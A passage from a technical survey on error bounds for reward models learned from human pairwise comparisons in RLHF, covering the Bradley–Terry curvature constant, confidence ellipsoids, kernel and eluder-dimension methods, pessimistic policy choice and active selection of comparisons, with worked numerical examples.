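Let u be the true reward difference on a question and v the estimate's. Between u and v, the slope of σ is at least 1/κ, so |u − v| ≤ κ·|p − q|. Squaring both sides also squares κ:

Σ (v_s − u_s)² ≤ 2κ²·log(|F|/δ).

For the Bradley–Terry model, there is a better route that skips the probabilities. Define ψ(x) = log cosh(x/2), whose second derivative is the slope of σ. A short calculation gives

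−log(1 − h²) = ½ψ(u) + ½ψ(v) − ψ((u + v)/2).

This is the gap between the average of ψ at two points and its value halfway between them. A function whose second derivative is at least 1/κ has a gap of at least (u − v)²/(8κ), and therefore

Σ (v_s − u_s)² ≤ 8κ·log(|F|/δ).

Since κ is never below 4, this bound is at least as good as the first, and for large κ it is much better. If κ is 22,000, the factor in front of the logarithm is 176,000 instead of 970 million. The first derivation leaves out how the noise changes. Where σ is flat, a difference in reward barely changes the probability, but the replies are also nearly certain, so they have little noise. The variance of a reply is p(1 − p), which is the slope of σ. A comparison's information about the reward difference is the squared slope divided by this variance, so only one factor of the slope remains.

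*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives constants that are too small. Its Lemma 3 bounds the summed squared probability errors by log(|F|/δ), omitting the factor of 2. Its Lemma 5 then assumes rewards between 0 and 1, where the slope of σ is at least 1/(2e), and multiplies the bound by 2e ≈ 5.4. The multiplier should be (2e)² ≈ 29.6, because the squared error is divided by the squared slope.

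A small example shows that the stated bound can fail more often than it allows. Suppose A and B are truly tied, the only other candidate puts A ahead by 0.15, and a person compares them 1,000 times. The false candidate fits better if A wins at least 519 times, which has a probability of about 12 percent. The squared reward errors then add up to 1,000 · 0.15² = 22.5. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, Lemma 5 bounds this sum by 20.1 with probability at least 95 percent. The bound with 8κ is 150. The correction changes the constants in the paper's theorems but not how their bounds grow with the number of comparisons.

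### Why near-certain answers are expensive

The curvature constant has a simple formula. If reward differences lie between −D and D, then

κ = 1/(σ(D)·(1 − σ(D))) = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

For rewards between −S and S, D is 2S, so κ grows like e^(2S). Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the example of S = 5, where κ exceeds 22,000. The last column of the table shows how many times a person would have to compare two options whose rewards differ by D before the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 0.5. I calculated these numbers with the usual large-sample formula.

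| Rewards between | Largest difference D | Better option wins | κ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| −3 and 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,622 |
| −5 and 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 88,114 |

Information about the size of a large lead comes almost entirely from upsets, the rare cases where the worse option wins. At a lead of 10, there is one upset in about 22,000 comparisons. The probability of seeing no upsets in 1,000 comparisons is 96 percent if the lead is 10 and 40 percent if it is 7, so such a run rules out small leads but hardly distinguishes 7 from 10. Large leads are not unusual in language models. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions questions with a unique correct solution, where one answer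 should beat another almost every time.

A learner that can choose its questions may need far fewer comparisons. Suppose four other options lie between A and B, dividing the lead of 10 into five steps of 2. Comparing neighbours and adding the five estimated leads gives a standard error of 0.5 after about 950 comparisons in total, instead of 88,000. This works only if such options exist and the Bradley–Terry model holds along the whole chain, since systematic errors in the steps would also add up.

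### Using the slope where the data are

The constant κ uses the smallest slope anywhere in the allowed range, even if most of the comparisons were close. For linear rewards, the learner can use the slopes at the fitted reward differences instead. Let θ̂ be the best fit within a convex set Θ of weight vectors no longer than S, and let feature differences z_s have length at most 1. Because θ̂ minimises the log-loss over a convex set, the log-loss can't fall at first as θ moves away from θ̂ within the set. Taylor's theorem then gives

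L_t(θ) − L_t(θ̂) ≥ Σ a_s·⟨θ − θ̂, z_s⟩²,

where a_s is half of a weighted average of the slope of σ between the two reward differences ⟨θ̂, z_s⟩ and ⟨θ, z_s⟩. Replacing every slope by 1/κ gives the worst-case result: the summed squared reward errors are at most 2κ times the radius. This argument doesn't work for an arbitrary finite list, because a list isn't convex, and that is where the Hellinger argument is needed.

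The better result uses a property called self-concordance, which limits how quickly the curvature of a function can change. The second derivative of σ is σ′·(1 − 2σ), so it is never larger in absolute value than the slope σ′ itself. As a result, moving the reward difference by w changes the slope by a factor of at most e^|w|. Averaging this worst-case decline over the whole path gives

a_s ≥ σ′(⟨θ̂, z_s⟩)/(2 + |w_s|), with w_s = ⟨θ − θ̂, z_s⟩.

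The exponential has disappeared because the slope is still large at the start of the path, and the average includes that part. Two vectors in Θ are at most 2S apart, so |w_s| is at most 2S. Now define the matrix

H = Σ σ′(⟨θ̂, z_s⟩)·z_s z_s⊤,

which is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the log-loss at the estimate. Theorem 3.2 of Lee and colleagues, without its optional regularising term, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

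‖θ* − θ̂‖²_H ≤ (2 + 2S)·radius.

The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. For any pair with feature difference z, the error in the fitted reward difference is therefore at most

√((2 + 2S)·radius) · √(z⊤H⁻¹z).

The learner can compute everything in this expression from the questions and the fit, given S and δ. A comparison counts for less if the fitted model predicts a near-certain reply, and for more if it predicts that the two replies are about equally likely. The expression therefore depends on how often the learner's questions fell on the steep and flat parts of σ.

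The ellipsoid also makes the largest plausible reward of an option easier to compute, because it is just the fitted reward plus a margin. With a log-loss set, the learner has to solve an optimization problem for each option. But the ellipsoid is larger than necessary. In the simulated logistic bandits of Lee and colleagues, their algorithm had higher regret with the ellipsoid than with the log-loss set. After 10,000 rounds the log-loss sets themselves looked like ellipses, because the log-loss is close to quadratic in a small enough region. At that point the ellipsoid is too large mostly because of the factor 2 + 2S, which would be 2 if the log-loss were exactly quadratic.

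This use of local slopes developed over more than a decade of work on logistic bandits. As Ben Yahmed and colleagues recount, Filippi and colleagues (2010) replaced σ by its worst-case slope everywhere and obtained regret of order κ√T. Faury and colleagues (2020) reduced this to order d√T + d²κ, apart from factors of S and logarithms, so that κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T. Abeille and colleagues (2021) introduced a confidence set based on the log-loss and proved a lower bound of order (d/S)·√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average slope at the best option. In this bound, a flatter σ makes the problem easier because these papers measure regret as a loss in the probability of a yes. If the best option has a 99.9 percent chance of a yes, even a large mistake about its reward causes little loss in that probability. A flatter σ makes the problem harder when the goal is to estimate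 the reward itself.

Lee and colleagues slightly extended a self-concordance lemma from Abeille and colleagues. They use it for the ellipsoid but avoid it in their main regret proof, because it would bring back a factor of S that they had removed from the radius.

### A radius of 80 in units of reward

The running example has ten features, S = 2, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 comparisons. Suppose the learner spreads them evenly, with 100 comparisons in each of ten perpendicular directions and feature differences of length 1. Suppose also that the best fit has length 2 and gives a reward difference of 0.63 in every direction. The slope of σ there is 0.227, so H is 22.7 times the identity matrix. With the radius of 79.8, the error on a reward difference in any direction is at most

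√(6 · 79.8/22.7) ≈ 4.6.

The true and fitted reward differences both lie between −2 and 2, so the error cannot exceed 4. After 1,000 comparisons, the ellipsoid gives no information about the size of a single reward difference.

The worst-case slope gives a slightly tighter bound here. Reward differences between −2 and 2 give κ = 9.5, so the bound is √(2 · 9.5 · 79.8/100) ≈ 3.9. Self-concordance helps only when the range is larger. If the best fit again has the maximum length, spread equally over the ten directions, the worst-case method multiplies the radius by 301 for S = 5, while self-concordance multiplies it by 85. For S = 10, the factors are about 44,000 and 565.

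A smaller radius makes more difference than either choice. The Gaussian prior of Clerico and colleagues gave a radius of at most 20.0 in this example. The self-concordance step can also be sharper. The factor 2 + 2S assumes that θ* is as far from θ̂ as possible. Replacing 2S with their actual distance E gives 22.7·E² ≤ (2 + E)·20.0, so E ≤ 1.84. This guarantee holds for every direction at all times.

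For comparison, the standard 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 1.96/√22.7 ≈ 0.41. The table shows what separates 0.41 from 4.6.

| Bound after 1,000 comparisons | Holds for | Radius | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample interval | one direction, at one time | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| Large-sample ellipsoid | all directions, at one time | 9.2 | 0.90 |
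| Gaussian prior, sharper self-concordance | all directions, at all times | 20.0 | 1.84 |
| Radius of Lee and colleagues, worst-case slope | all directions, at all times | 79.8 | 3.90 |
| Radius of Lee and colleagues, their Theorem 3.2 | all directions, at all times | 79.8 | 4.60 |

The textbook interval is valid only for a direction that the developer chooses before seeing the replies. If the developer searches for the pair with the largest fitted lead and then computes its interval, the true coverage can be well below 95 percent. The second row of the table allows for such a search, which more than doubles the error bound. Both large-sample rows also assume that the number of comparisons is fixed in advance and that the questions don't depend on earlier replies. Even then, they are approximations that become accurate only as the number of comparisons grows.

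Part of the remaining gap comes from weaknesses in the proofs. The increase from 0.90 to 1.84 arises partly because the bound must hold at all times and under any rule for choosing questions, but also from some looseness in the Gaussian formula and in the use of self-concordance. The developer gets no stronger guarantee from the increase from 1.84 to 4.60.

The same gap appears in the number of comparisons needed for an error of 0.5. With the same even spread and fitted differences, the textbook interval needs about 680 comparisons, the Gaussian prior with the sharper inequality about 14,500, and Theorem 3.2 with its own radius about 137,000. These numbers are for ten features and rewards that never differ by more than 2.

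### Where κ remains

A bound depends on κ again if it measures reward error without including the slopes. The ellipsoid in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* has one factor of κ in the squared error because it measures distance with the matrix V, which is the sum of z_s z_s⊤, without slopes, plus a small multiple of the identity. The bound by Zhu and colleagues for a fixed data set has a factor of order κ² in the same place. The reduction from κ² to κ is the same as in the step from 2κ² to 8κ above.

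The paper keeps the remaining κ because V and its inverse take little computation to update after each comparison. A learner using H has to recompute it whenever the estimate changes, since all the slopes change too. The paper also notes that the factor avoided by using H returns when other researchers later derive a regret bound from the confidence set. In the running example, the expression √(z⊤H⁻¹z) shows why. Using H removes only the penalty for near-certain comparisons that could have occurred but didn't. If the learner has compared options in some direction only when one was almost certain to win, the entries of H for that direction are tiny, and the margin is as large as κ would have made it.

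Error bounds for neural reward models can also grow with κ. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the mean squared reward error of a network fitted to a fixed data set of independent comparisons. They divide by κ₂, the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over a range of reward differences. In the Bradley–Terry model this curvature is the slope of σ, so 1/κ₂ is the κ of this section. They also divide by a measure of how evenly the data cover the pairs of options. The rest of the bound falls like N^(−β/(d+2β)) for N comparisons, up to logarithms, where d is now the number of inputs to the network and β measures the smoothness of the true reward function. With ten inputs and β = 2, halving this part of the bound takes about 128 times as many comparisons.

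The definition of κ₂ appears to cover too small a range, because it takes the smallest curvature over reward differences no larger than the largest single reward. In the paper's simulations, the two options have rewards 2·sin(…) and −2·sin(…), so the largest reward is 2 but the difference can reach 4. Extending the range to 4 raises κ from 9.5 to 57.

Until recently, every known guarantee for online RLHF also included this exponential factor. Chen and colleagues trace it to the step derived in this section, where proofs bound errors in the win probabilities and then divide by the slope of σ. They argue that the algorithms are also partly responsible, because many draw one answer from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference model. As the policy improves, its answers beat the reference answers almost every time, so the feedback can no longer be used to tell which of the good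 answers is best.

For example, suppose the best answer has a reward 5 higher than the policy's current answer. Against a rival with the same reward as the current answer, the best answer wins 99.3 percent of the time and the current one 50 percent. Against a rival with a reward 5 lower than the current answer, they win 99.995 and 99.3 percent of the time. The same difference in reward therefore changes the win rate by 49 percentage points against the first rival and by less than 1 against the second.

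Chen and colleagues turn this observation into a lemma. If the current answer's reward is at most 1 above the rival's, then the reward gap between the best answer and the current one is at most 20·R_max times the gap between their probabilities of beating that rival, where R_max is the width of the reward range. This factor grows linearly with the range, whereas κ would grow exponentially. The proof uses the fact that the best answer beats any rival at least half the time. If the current answer is far worse than the best one, it must therefore win noticeably less often than the best one against a rival of similar or higher quality than itself.

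Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in intervals. In each one, it compares new answers with those of a fixed rival policy and explores answers that might have a high win rate against it. The learned policy then becomes the rival for the next interval, so the rival improves along with the policy. The number of comparisons SE-POPO needs grows only polynomially with R_max, which settles a question raised by Xie and colleagues (2024), who suspected that exponential growth might be unavoidable. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this approach and also measures regret in win probabilities. For general reward classes, Ben Yahmed and colleagues confine κ to a lower-order term of their regret bound.

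These results concern the quality of the chosen answers, and choosing good answers is easier than estimating the reward difference of every pair. If there are only two options and one has a reward higher by 10, a learner can identify the better one after a few comparisons. Estimating the difference to within 0.5 still takes tens of thousands of comparisons, because there is no intermediate option to compare them with and each reply gives almost no information about the size of the difference.

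## What does the bound say about comparisons and policies nobody has judged?

The guarantees so far limit the error on comparisons that people have judged. But a developer wants to use the reward model on other pairs, and a chatbot trained on it will write answers that nobody has judged. The bound applies to a new pair only if the class of reward functions links that pair's reward difference to the differences already tested.

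### Linear rewards

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the fitted weights, so that the error on a new pair with feature difference z is ⟨Δ, z⟩. If z is a combination of earlier questions, z = Σ c_s z_s, then the error on z is the same combination of the earlier errors. Write σ′_s for the slope of σ at the fitted reward difference on question s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|⟨Δ, z⟩| ≤ √(Σ c_s²/σ′_s) · √(Σ σ′_s⟨Δ, z_s⟩²).

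The second factor, ‖Δ‖_H, is below √((2 + 2S)·radius) within the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues. Usually z can be built from earlier questions in many ways, and the best one makes the first factor equal to √(z⊤H⁻¹z). This number is small if z can be built from many comparisons with a small coefficient on each. The width of the pair, the largest disagreement between two models in the set, is at most twice the resulting error limit.

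For example, suppose answers have two features, accuracy and length, and θ has length at most 2. A person judges 500 pairs of equally long answers that differ by 1 in accuracy, so z = (1, 0) for every pair. The fit gives accuracy a weight of 1, where the slope of σ is 0.197. With δ = 0.05, the Gaussian-prior radius of Clerico and colleagues is at most 6.6, and the fitted accuracy weight is within 0.63 of the true one.

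The length weight never enters the log-loss, so it could be anywhere between about −2 and 2. A million more comparisons of equally long answers wouldn't change this. H has no inverse here, and many algorithms add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. This makes the formula finite, but for an untested direction the result reflects the assumed limit on θ, not the replies.

Now the person judges 500 more pairs with z = (0.6, 0.8), and the fitted lead is again 1. Nobody has compared two answers that differ only in length, but (0, 1) = 1.25·(0.6, 0.8) − 0.75·(1, 0), so the two kinds of question together determine the length weight. Its error limit is 1.11. The limit for the accuracy weight rises from 0.63 to 0.76 because the radius grows to 9.5 when the questions cover a second direction. The learner can still use the earlier limit of 0.63, because the confidence sequence holds at all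 times simultaneously.

### Kernel classes

Without a list of features, a kernel has to provide the link between pairs. In *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause measure the similarity of two comparisons, (A, B) and (C, D), with what they call the dueling kernel:

k_D((A, B), (C, D)) = k(A, C) + k(B, D) − k(A, D) − k(B, C).

They prove that, under mild conditions, learning a reward function from comparisons with kernel k is the same problem as learning a function of pairs from absolute judgements with kernel k_D. For a new pair z, let k_t(z) list its similarities to the t comparisons so far, and let K_t contain the similarities of those comparisons to each other. The uncertainty about z is then w_t(z), where

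w_t(z)² = k_D(z, z) − k_t(z)⊤(K_t + λκI)⁻¹k_t(z),

and λ is the strength of the penalty in the fit. The second term is the amount of uncertainty that the past comparisons remove.

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 for every option, and A and B have similarity 0. Before any comparison, w_t² for this pair is 2. After very many comparisons of A with B, it is close to 0. If A′ has similarity 0.9 to A and 0 to B, then w_t² for A′ against B falls to 2 − 1.9²/2 ≈ 0.20, even though nobody has judged a comparison involving A′. It stays at 2 for two options that resemble neither A nor B.

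Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all pairs and all times at once. It limits the error in the fitted probability that one option beats the other to β_t·w_t(z), with

β_t = B + ½·√((2κ/λ)·(γ_t + log(1/δ))).

B is the limit on the kernel norm, and γ_t is the information gain, the largest value of ½·log det(I + K_t/(λκ)) over all choices of t questions. For common kernels, γ_t grows at the same rate as the logarithm of the covering number. β_t therefore avoids the √t in the radius of Xu and colleagues, which improves the regret bound by a factor of T^(1/4).

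The constants are still large. The paper defines κ over reward differences up to B, but the rewards of two dissimilar options can differ by √2·B. With κ defined over this larger range and B = 2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a person would have to compare the same two options about 1,600 times before the bound on the probability error falls below 1.

One experiment tests how much the choice of class matters. It uses the same optimistic rule with four different confidence sets to maximise the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks, from yes/no replies about single options. The sets from the new theorem gave the lowest regret. A method that treated every option separately, with no transfer between them, learned more slowly. With a linear model, regret kept growing in proportion to time because the function isn't linear, so in the long run transfer through the wrong class is worse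 than treating every option separately.

### One bit for two whole trajectories

The person may also compare two sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot at the same task. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies this case. Each attempt has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The person gives one bit of feedback per comparison, which follows the Bradley–Terry model with the difference of the two total rewards. The feature difference is the sum of the features over one attempt minus the sum over the other, so the same logistic regression applies.

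The bound now has to transfer from trajectory totals to single steps. The reward of a step that occurs in both trajectories cancels out, and the rewards of two steps that always occur together can't be separated. The range of reward differences also grows with the length of the task, which makes κ about 22,000 for ten steps.

The learner also can't compute the width of a trajectory before choosing a policy, because the outcome of each action is partly random. Pavlovic and colleagues instead add a random function to the fitted reward, drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) whose variance is largest where past comparisons provide the least information. The learner must also estimate where its actions lead, and the error bound for these estimates must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. The covering number is the number of functions needed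 to approximate all of these value functions to a given accuracy. For rough kernels, its logarithm can grow like a high power of the number of episodes.

The regret of their algorithm, PROSTO, nevertheless grows more slowly than the number of episodes K for all Matérn kernels. For a kernel with smoothness 5/2 and two input dimensions, the regret bound grows like K^0.80, so halving the bound on average regret takes about 33 times as many episodes. With ten input dimensions, the regret bound grows like K^0.97, and halving the bound on average regret takes about a billion times as many. The regret bound is also proportional to κ. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

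For single options, Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, use the dueling kernel with Thompson sampling. This method draws a random plausible reward function and picks the option that is best under it. Changing the rival option shifts every advantage by the same constant, so the option with the largest advantage under the drawn function is the same for any rival. This helps them prove that the method performs as well as ordinary Thompson sampling with numerical scores. A variant draws both options of the pair in this way.

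### Why covering numbers are not enough

An arbitrary class of reward functions has no matrix to invert. The covering number still gives a radius, but it doesn't limit the error on new questions. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example. Suppose one of 1,000 options has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and each of 1,000 candidate functions assigns reward 1 to a different option. The logarithm of the number of candidates is only 6.9. Predicting 0 for every option is right 99.9 percent of the time, so a low average error is easy to reach. But even if the learner observes rewards without noise, each question about an option with reward 0 rules out just one candidate, and finding the good option takes about 500 questions on average.

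They therefore introduce a second measure of complexity, the eluder dimension. An option a is ε-independent of earlier options a_1, …, a_n if there are two functions f and g in the class with

√(Σ (f(a_i) − g(a_i))²) ≤ ε and f(a) − g(a) > ε.

If an option a is independent of those already tested, two functions can agree closely on all the tested options and still disagree about a. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some ε′ ≥ ε. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who tries to present poorly understood options for as long as possible. In the example, the opponent can do this 1,000 times. For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε).

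The dimension limits how often the learner can meet a wide question. Suppose the confidence set contains all functions whose summed squared distance from the estimate on past questions is at most β. Then Russo and Van Roy prove that the width of the chosen option exceeds ε at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · (eluder dimension at scale ε)

times. To see why, suppose the width at the current option is more than ε, so two functions in the set differ there by more than ε. Take any group of earlier options on which the current one is dependent. The two functions must have a summed squared difference of more than ε² on that group, since otherwise they would also agree on the current option. Their summed squared difference on all past options is at most 4β, so there can be fewer than 4β/ε² such groups without overlap. But in a long sequence of wide questions, some question must depend on many separate groups,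 because each group of mutually independent questions can be only as long as the eluder dimension. The sequence therefore has to end.

With eluder dimension 10, β = 20 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 3,210 wide questions. The result guarantees that a learner who keeps asking wide questions will eventually run out of them, but the width may stay large for an option the learner never asks about.

This definition uses squared differences, which suit numerical rewards. For models with a curved link such as σ, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension contains the square of the ratio of the link's steepest slope to its flattest. With rewards between −5 and 5, this factor is about 30 million.

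### An eluder dimension for comparisons

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove this factor with a new definition. They call a pair z independent of the earlier pairs if some candidate has a total expected excess log-loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs, but

σ′(u)·(u − v)² > ε²,

where u is the true reward difference on z and v is the candidate's. The slope σ′(u) makes an error count less if the answer is nearly certain. Both conditions are now in the same unit, since the expected excess log-loss of a candidate close to the truth is also proportional to σ′(u)·(u − v)². They call the longest sequence of independent pairs the locally sensitive eluder dimension, d_σ. For linear rewards it is of order d·log(1 + 1/ε), without κ.

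Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed keeping the old kind of dimension but applying it only to candidates near the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that the proof has a gap, because it requires the estimate to be accurate for all options but only limits how often it is inaccurate for the options the learner chose. The number of rounds in which the estimate is inaccurate for at least one option could still grow in proportion to T.

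Their confidence set has the radius

β_t = 5/2 + 60·(2S + 1)·log(N_T·(e + log(1 + t))/δ),

where rewards lie between −S and S, and N_T is the covering number of the excess log-losses at spacing 1/T. A companion inequality turns the observed log-loss into expected log-loss. With high probability, every candidate in the set has a total expected excess log-loss of at most 4β_t on the questions so far.

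The factor of 60 makes this radius very large. In the running example, with ten features, 1,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences between −2 and 2 (S = 1), the radius is about 15,900, compared with 20.0 for the better Gaussian prior. The set would contain the coin-flip model for the first 32,000 comparisons, whatever the person answered.

### The pair-selection rule and its regret

The algorithm, GINOP (Generic INformative OPtimism), chooses both options at once. If f̂ is the best fit and ω(x, x′) the width of a pair, it picks the pair that maximises

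f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

Comparing an option with itself has width zero, so the rule favours two good options about whose difference the set still disagrees.

If the true function is in the set, the average regret of the chosen pair (x, x′) is at most its width, ω(x, x′). To see why, let x* be the best option. The true gap between x* and x is at most the fitted gap plus ω(x*, x). Because the rule chose (x, x′) over (x*, x′), the fitted gap is at most ω(x, x′) − ω(x*, x′). The true gap is therefore at most ω(x*, x) + ω(x, x′) − ω(x*, x′). Exchanging x and x′ gives the corresponding bound for x′. When the two bounds are added, the widths involving x* cancel, so twice the average regret is at most 2·ω(x, x′).

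It remains to add up the widths. Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret after T rounds is at most

√(4·T·d_σ·log(N_T/δ)) + κ·d_σ²·log(N_T/δ).

The 4 is one over the slope of σ at zero. It appears because the learner ends up comparing nearly optimal options, whose reward differences are close to zero. More exactly, the slope at the chosen pair is at least 1/4 minus half the pair's regret. The slope can therefore be near zero only in rounds with high regret, which contribute the second term.

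For linear rewards, the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³. The first term matches a known lower bound for comparisons and grows at the same rate as Russo and Van Roy's bound for a learner who observes the rewards directly. In this sense, Ben Yahmed and colleagues call preferences as statistically efficient as direct rewards. Like other regret bounds, this one limits the reward lost by choosing imperfect options but does not guarantee that every estimated reward difference is accurate.

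The run also has to be very long. With ten features and S = 2, κ is 57 and κd³ is about 57,000, so if the hidden constants were 1, the first term would overtake the second only after about 8 million rounds. For kernel classes, the leading term is γ_T·√T, which is larger than the √(γ_T·T) of Kayal and colleagues. With one input dimension and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, the two terms grow as T^0.67 and T^0.58.

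### The experiments with GINOP

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier methods whose bounds are of order κd√T. When the reward was the one-dimensional Ackley function, GINOP clearly beat the methods of Xu and colleagues and of Pásztor and colleagues, and did about as well as the multi-phase method of Kayal and colleagues, whose regret bound also avoids κ. When the reward was a cosine of a linear function, GINOP beat two methods based on small neural networks.

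They interpret the results as evidence that the treatment of κ matters. The comparison with the method of Kayal and colleagues is consistent with this, but the algorithms also choose pairs differently, and no experiment changes only the widths.

The proven radius can't explain the results either. In the linear test with ten features, the radius is about 34,000, but the total log-losses of two candidates can differ by at most 16,000 after 2,000 rounds, so the set would still contain every candidate. In the linear case, the paper computes widths by multiplying √(z⊤H⁻¹z) by a multiplier, but its description of the experiments gives no value for this multiplier, although it lists settings for the competing methods.

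### From pairs to policies

A policy's value is its average reward over prompts and answers. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the learner can estimate a policy's value only relative to a reference policy that answers the same prompts. For linear rewards this relative value is ⟨θ, v⟩, where v is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the reference policy's answers. The error limit is therefore the one for a pair, with v in place of z:

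√((2 + 2S)·radius) · √(v⊤H⁻¹v).

The confidence set covers all directions at once, so this holds even if the developer chose the policy after seeing the replies. Averaging can make a policy easier to evaluate than its individual answers. If half of its answers are longer than the reference answers and half are shorter by the same amount, the length component of v is zero and the unknown length weight doesn't affect the comparison. The formula assumes v is known, so estimating it from a sample of prompts adds further error.

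For a general class, the corresponding limit is the most that any two members of the set differ on the policy's average advantage. It is at most the average width of the pairs formed by the policy's answers and the reference answers.

### Coverage and pessimism

With a fixed data set, the learner can't collect comparisons in directions that the data miss. A coverage coefficient measures how serious this is for a given policy. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the version from Zhan and colleagues (2023). The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all candidate reward functions, of the error in the policy's advantage over the reference to the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. By definition, the error in that advantage is at most the coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the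 data.

For linear rewards the coefficient is √(v⊤Σ⁻¹v), where Σ is the average of zz⊤ over the data. In the example with accuracy and length, a policy whose answers are on average 0.5 more accurate and 0.5 longer than the reference answers has an infinite coefficient after the first 500 comparisons and a coefficient of 0.90 after all 1,000.

Choosing the policy with the highest fitted value requires good coverage of every policy it might be confused with, because the maximisation favours policies whose values the fit overestimates. A pessimistic learner needs less coverage. It computes each policy's lowest advantage over the reference under any model in the confidence set, and chooses the policy with the largest such value. If the true model is in the set, then for any competing policy π, the chosen policy's true advantage is at least its lowest advantage, which is at least the lowest advantage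 of π. That in turn is at least the true advantage of π minus the width of π. The chosen policy is therefore worse than π by at most the width of π, even if the data contain no information about most other policies.

The table applies this to two policies in the example.

| Policy, relative to the reference | Lowest advantage after 500 comparisons | Lowest advantage after 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
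| 0.5 more accurate, equally long | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 more accurate, 0.5 longer | −0.80 | 0.27 |

After 500 comparisons, the data don't determine the length weight, so a fitting program might return any value for it. If it returned 1, the fitted advantage would be 1.0 for the longer answers and 0.5 for the equally long ones, and a learner that relies only on the fitted values would choose the longer answers. The pessimistic learner chooses the equally long answers. After the other 500 comparisons, the fitted length weight is 0.5 with an error of at most 1.11, and the pessimistic learner switches to the longer answers.

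Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's cautious policy is pessimistic in this sense, and they analysed the approach for RLHF in 2023. Their bound for nonlinear rewards contains a constant term that remains no matter how much data there is, even without regularisation.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for nonlinear rewards without this constant. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ when Σ is computed from the gradients of the reward function instead of the features, so that α measures how well the data cover the least-tested direction. Their bound on the parameter error shrinks like 1/√n. Without regularisation, the policy with the highest fitted reward loses at most a multiple of this error divided by √α. This result doesn't require pessimism, but it does require data that test every direction. In the example, α is 0 after the first 500 comparisons, so the bound guarantees nothing. After all 1,000, α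 is 0.2.

The result assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover a learner who chooses questions based on earlier replies. For nonlinear rewards, the parameters must also lie in a ball whose allowed size shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of parameters, which rules out most neural networks. The smallest slope of σ is also a factor in the bound. For linear rewards, the bound limits the error in the length weight to 2.4 after 1,000 comparisons, while the ellipsoid limits it to 1.11 and holds at all times.

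They also ran a small experiment on the importance of coverage. An 84-parameter reward model fitted to 100 simulated comparisons in HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, correctly predicted 73 percent of 10,000 preferences. Adding 50 comparisons chosen at random raised this to 77 percent, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue instead raised it to 96 percent.

Pessimism can't replace such questions. If the best policy depends on an untested direction, the width for that policy is as large as the assumptions allow, and the pessimistic policy has no useful guarantee. If longer answers were much better in the example, a pessimistic learner restricted to the first 500 comparisons would still choose equally long answers, and more data of the same kind would never correct this.

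## How is the bound used to choose the next question?

In the example with accuracy and length, 500 comparisons of equally long answers revealed nothing about the weight on length. A learner that tracks a confidence set can notice such a gap, because the models in the set still disagree about answers of different lengths. The basic procedure repeats four steps:

1. Fit the reward model and compute the confidence set from all replies so far.
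2. Among the pairs that matter for the goal, find the one with the largest width.
3. Ask the person to compare that pair and add the reply to the data.
4. Stop when the widths of all pairs that matter are below a chosen tolerance.

The confidence sequence holds at all times simultaneously, so the reward errors are within the tolerance whenever the learner stops, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The best stopping rule depends on the goal. In the running example with ten features, the Gaussian-prior bound limits every error to 0.5 after about 14,500 comparisons. If the goal is only to identify the better answer in each of the ten directions, the learner can stop once the error limit is smaller than the fitted lead. The fitted leads in this example are 0.63, so this takes about 8,900 comparisons.

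### What one good question is worth

For linear rewards, the width of a pair with feature difference z is proportional to √(z⊤H⁻¹z). Suppose H includes the identity matrix as a regulariser. After the 500 comparisons of equally long answers, its entry for accuracy is about 99 and its entry for length is 1. With a fixed radius, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det H), and one more comparison multiplies the determinant by

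1 + σ′·z⊤H⁻¹z,

where σ′ is the slope of σ at the fitted reward difference. Another pair of equally long answers multiplies it by 1.002. A pair that differs only in length multiplies it by 1.25, which shrinks the ellipsoid as much as 126 more pairs of equally long answers would.

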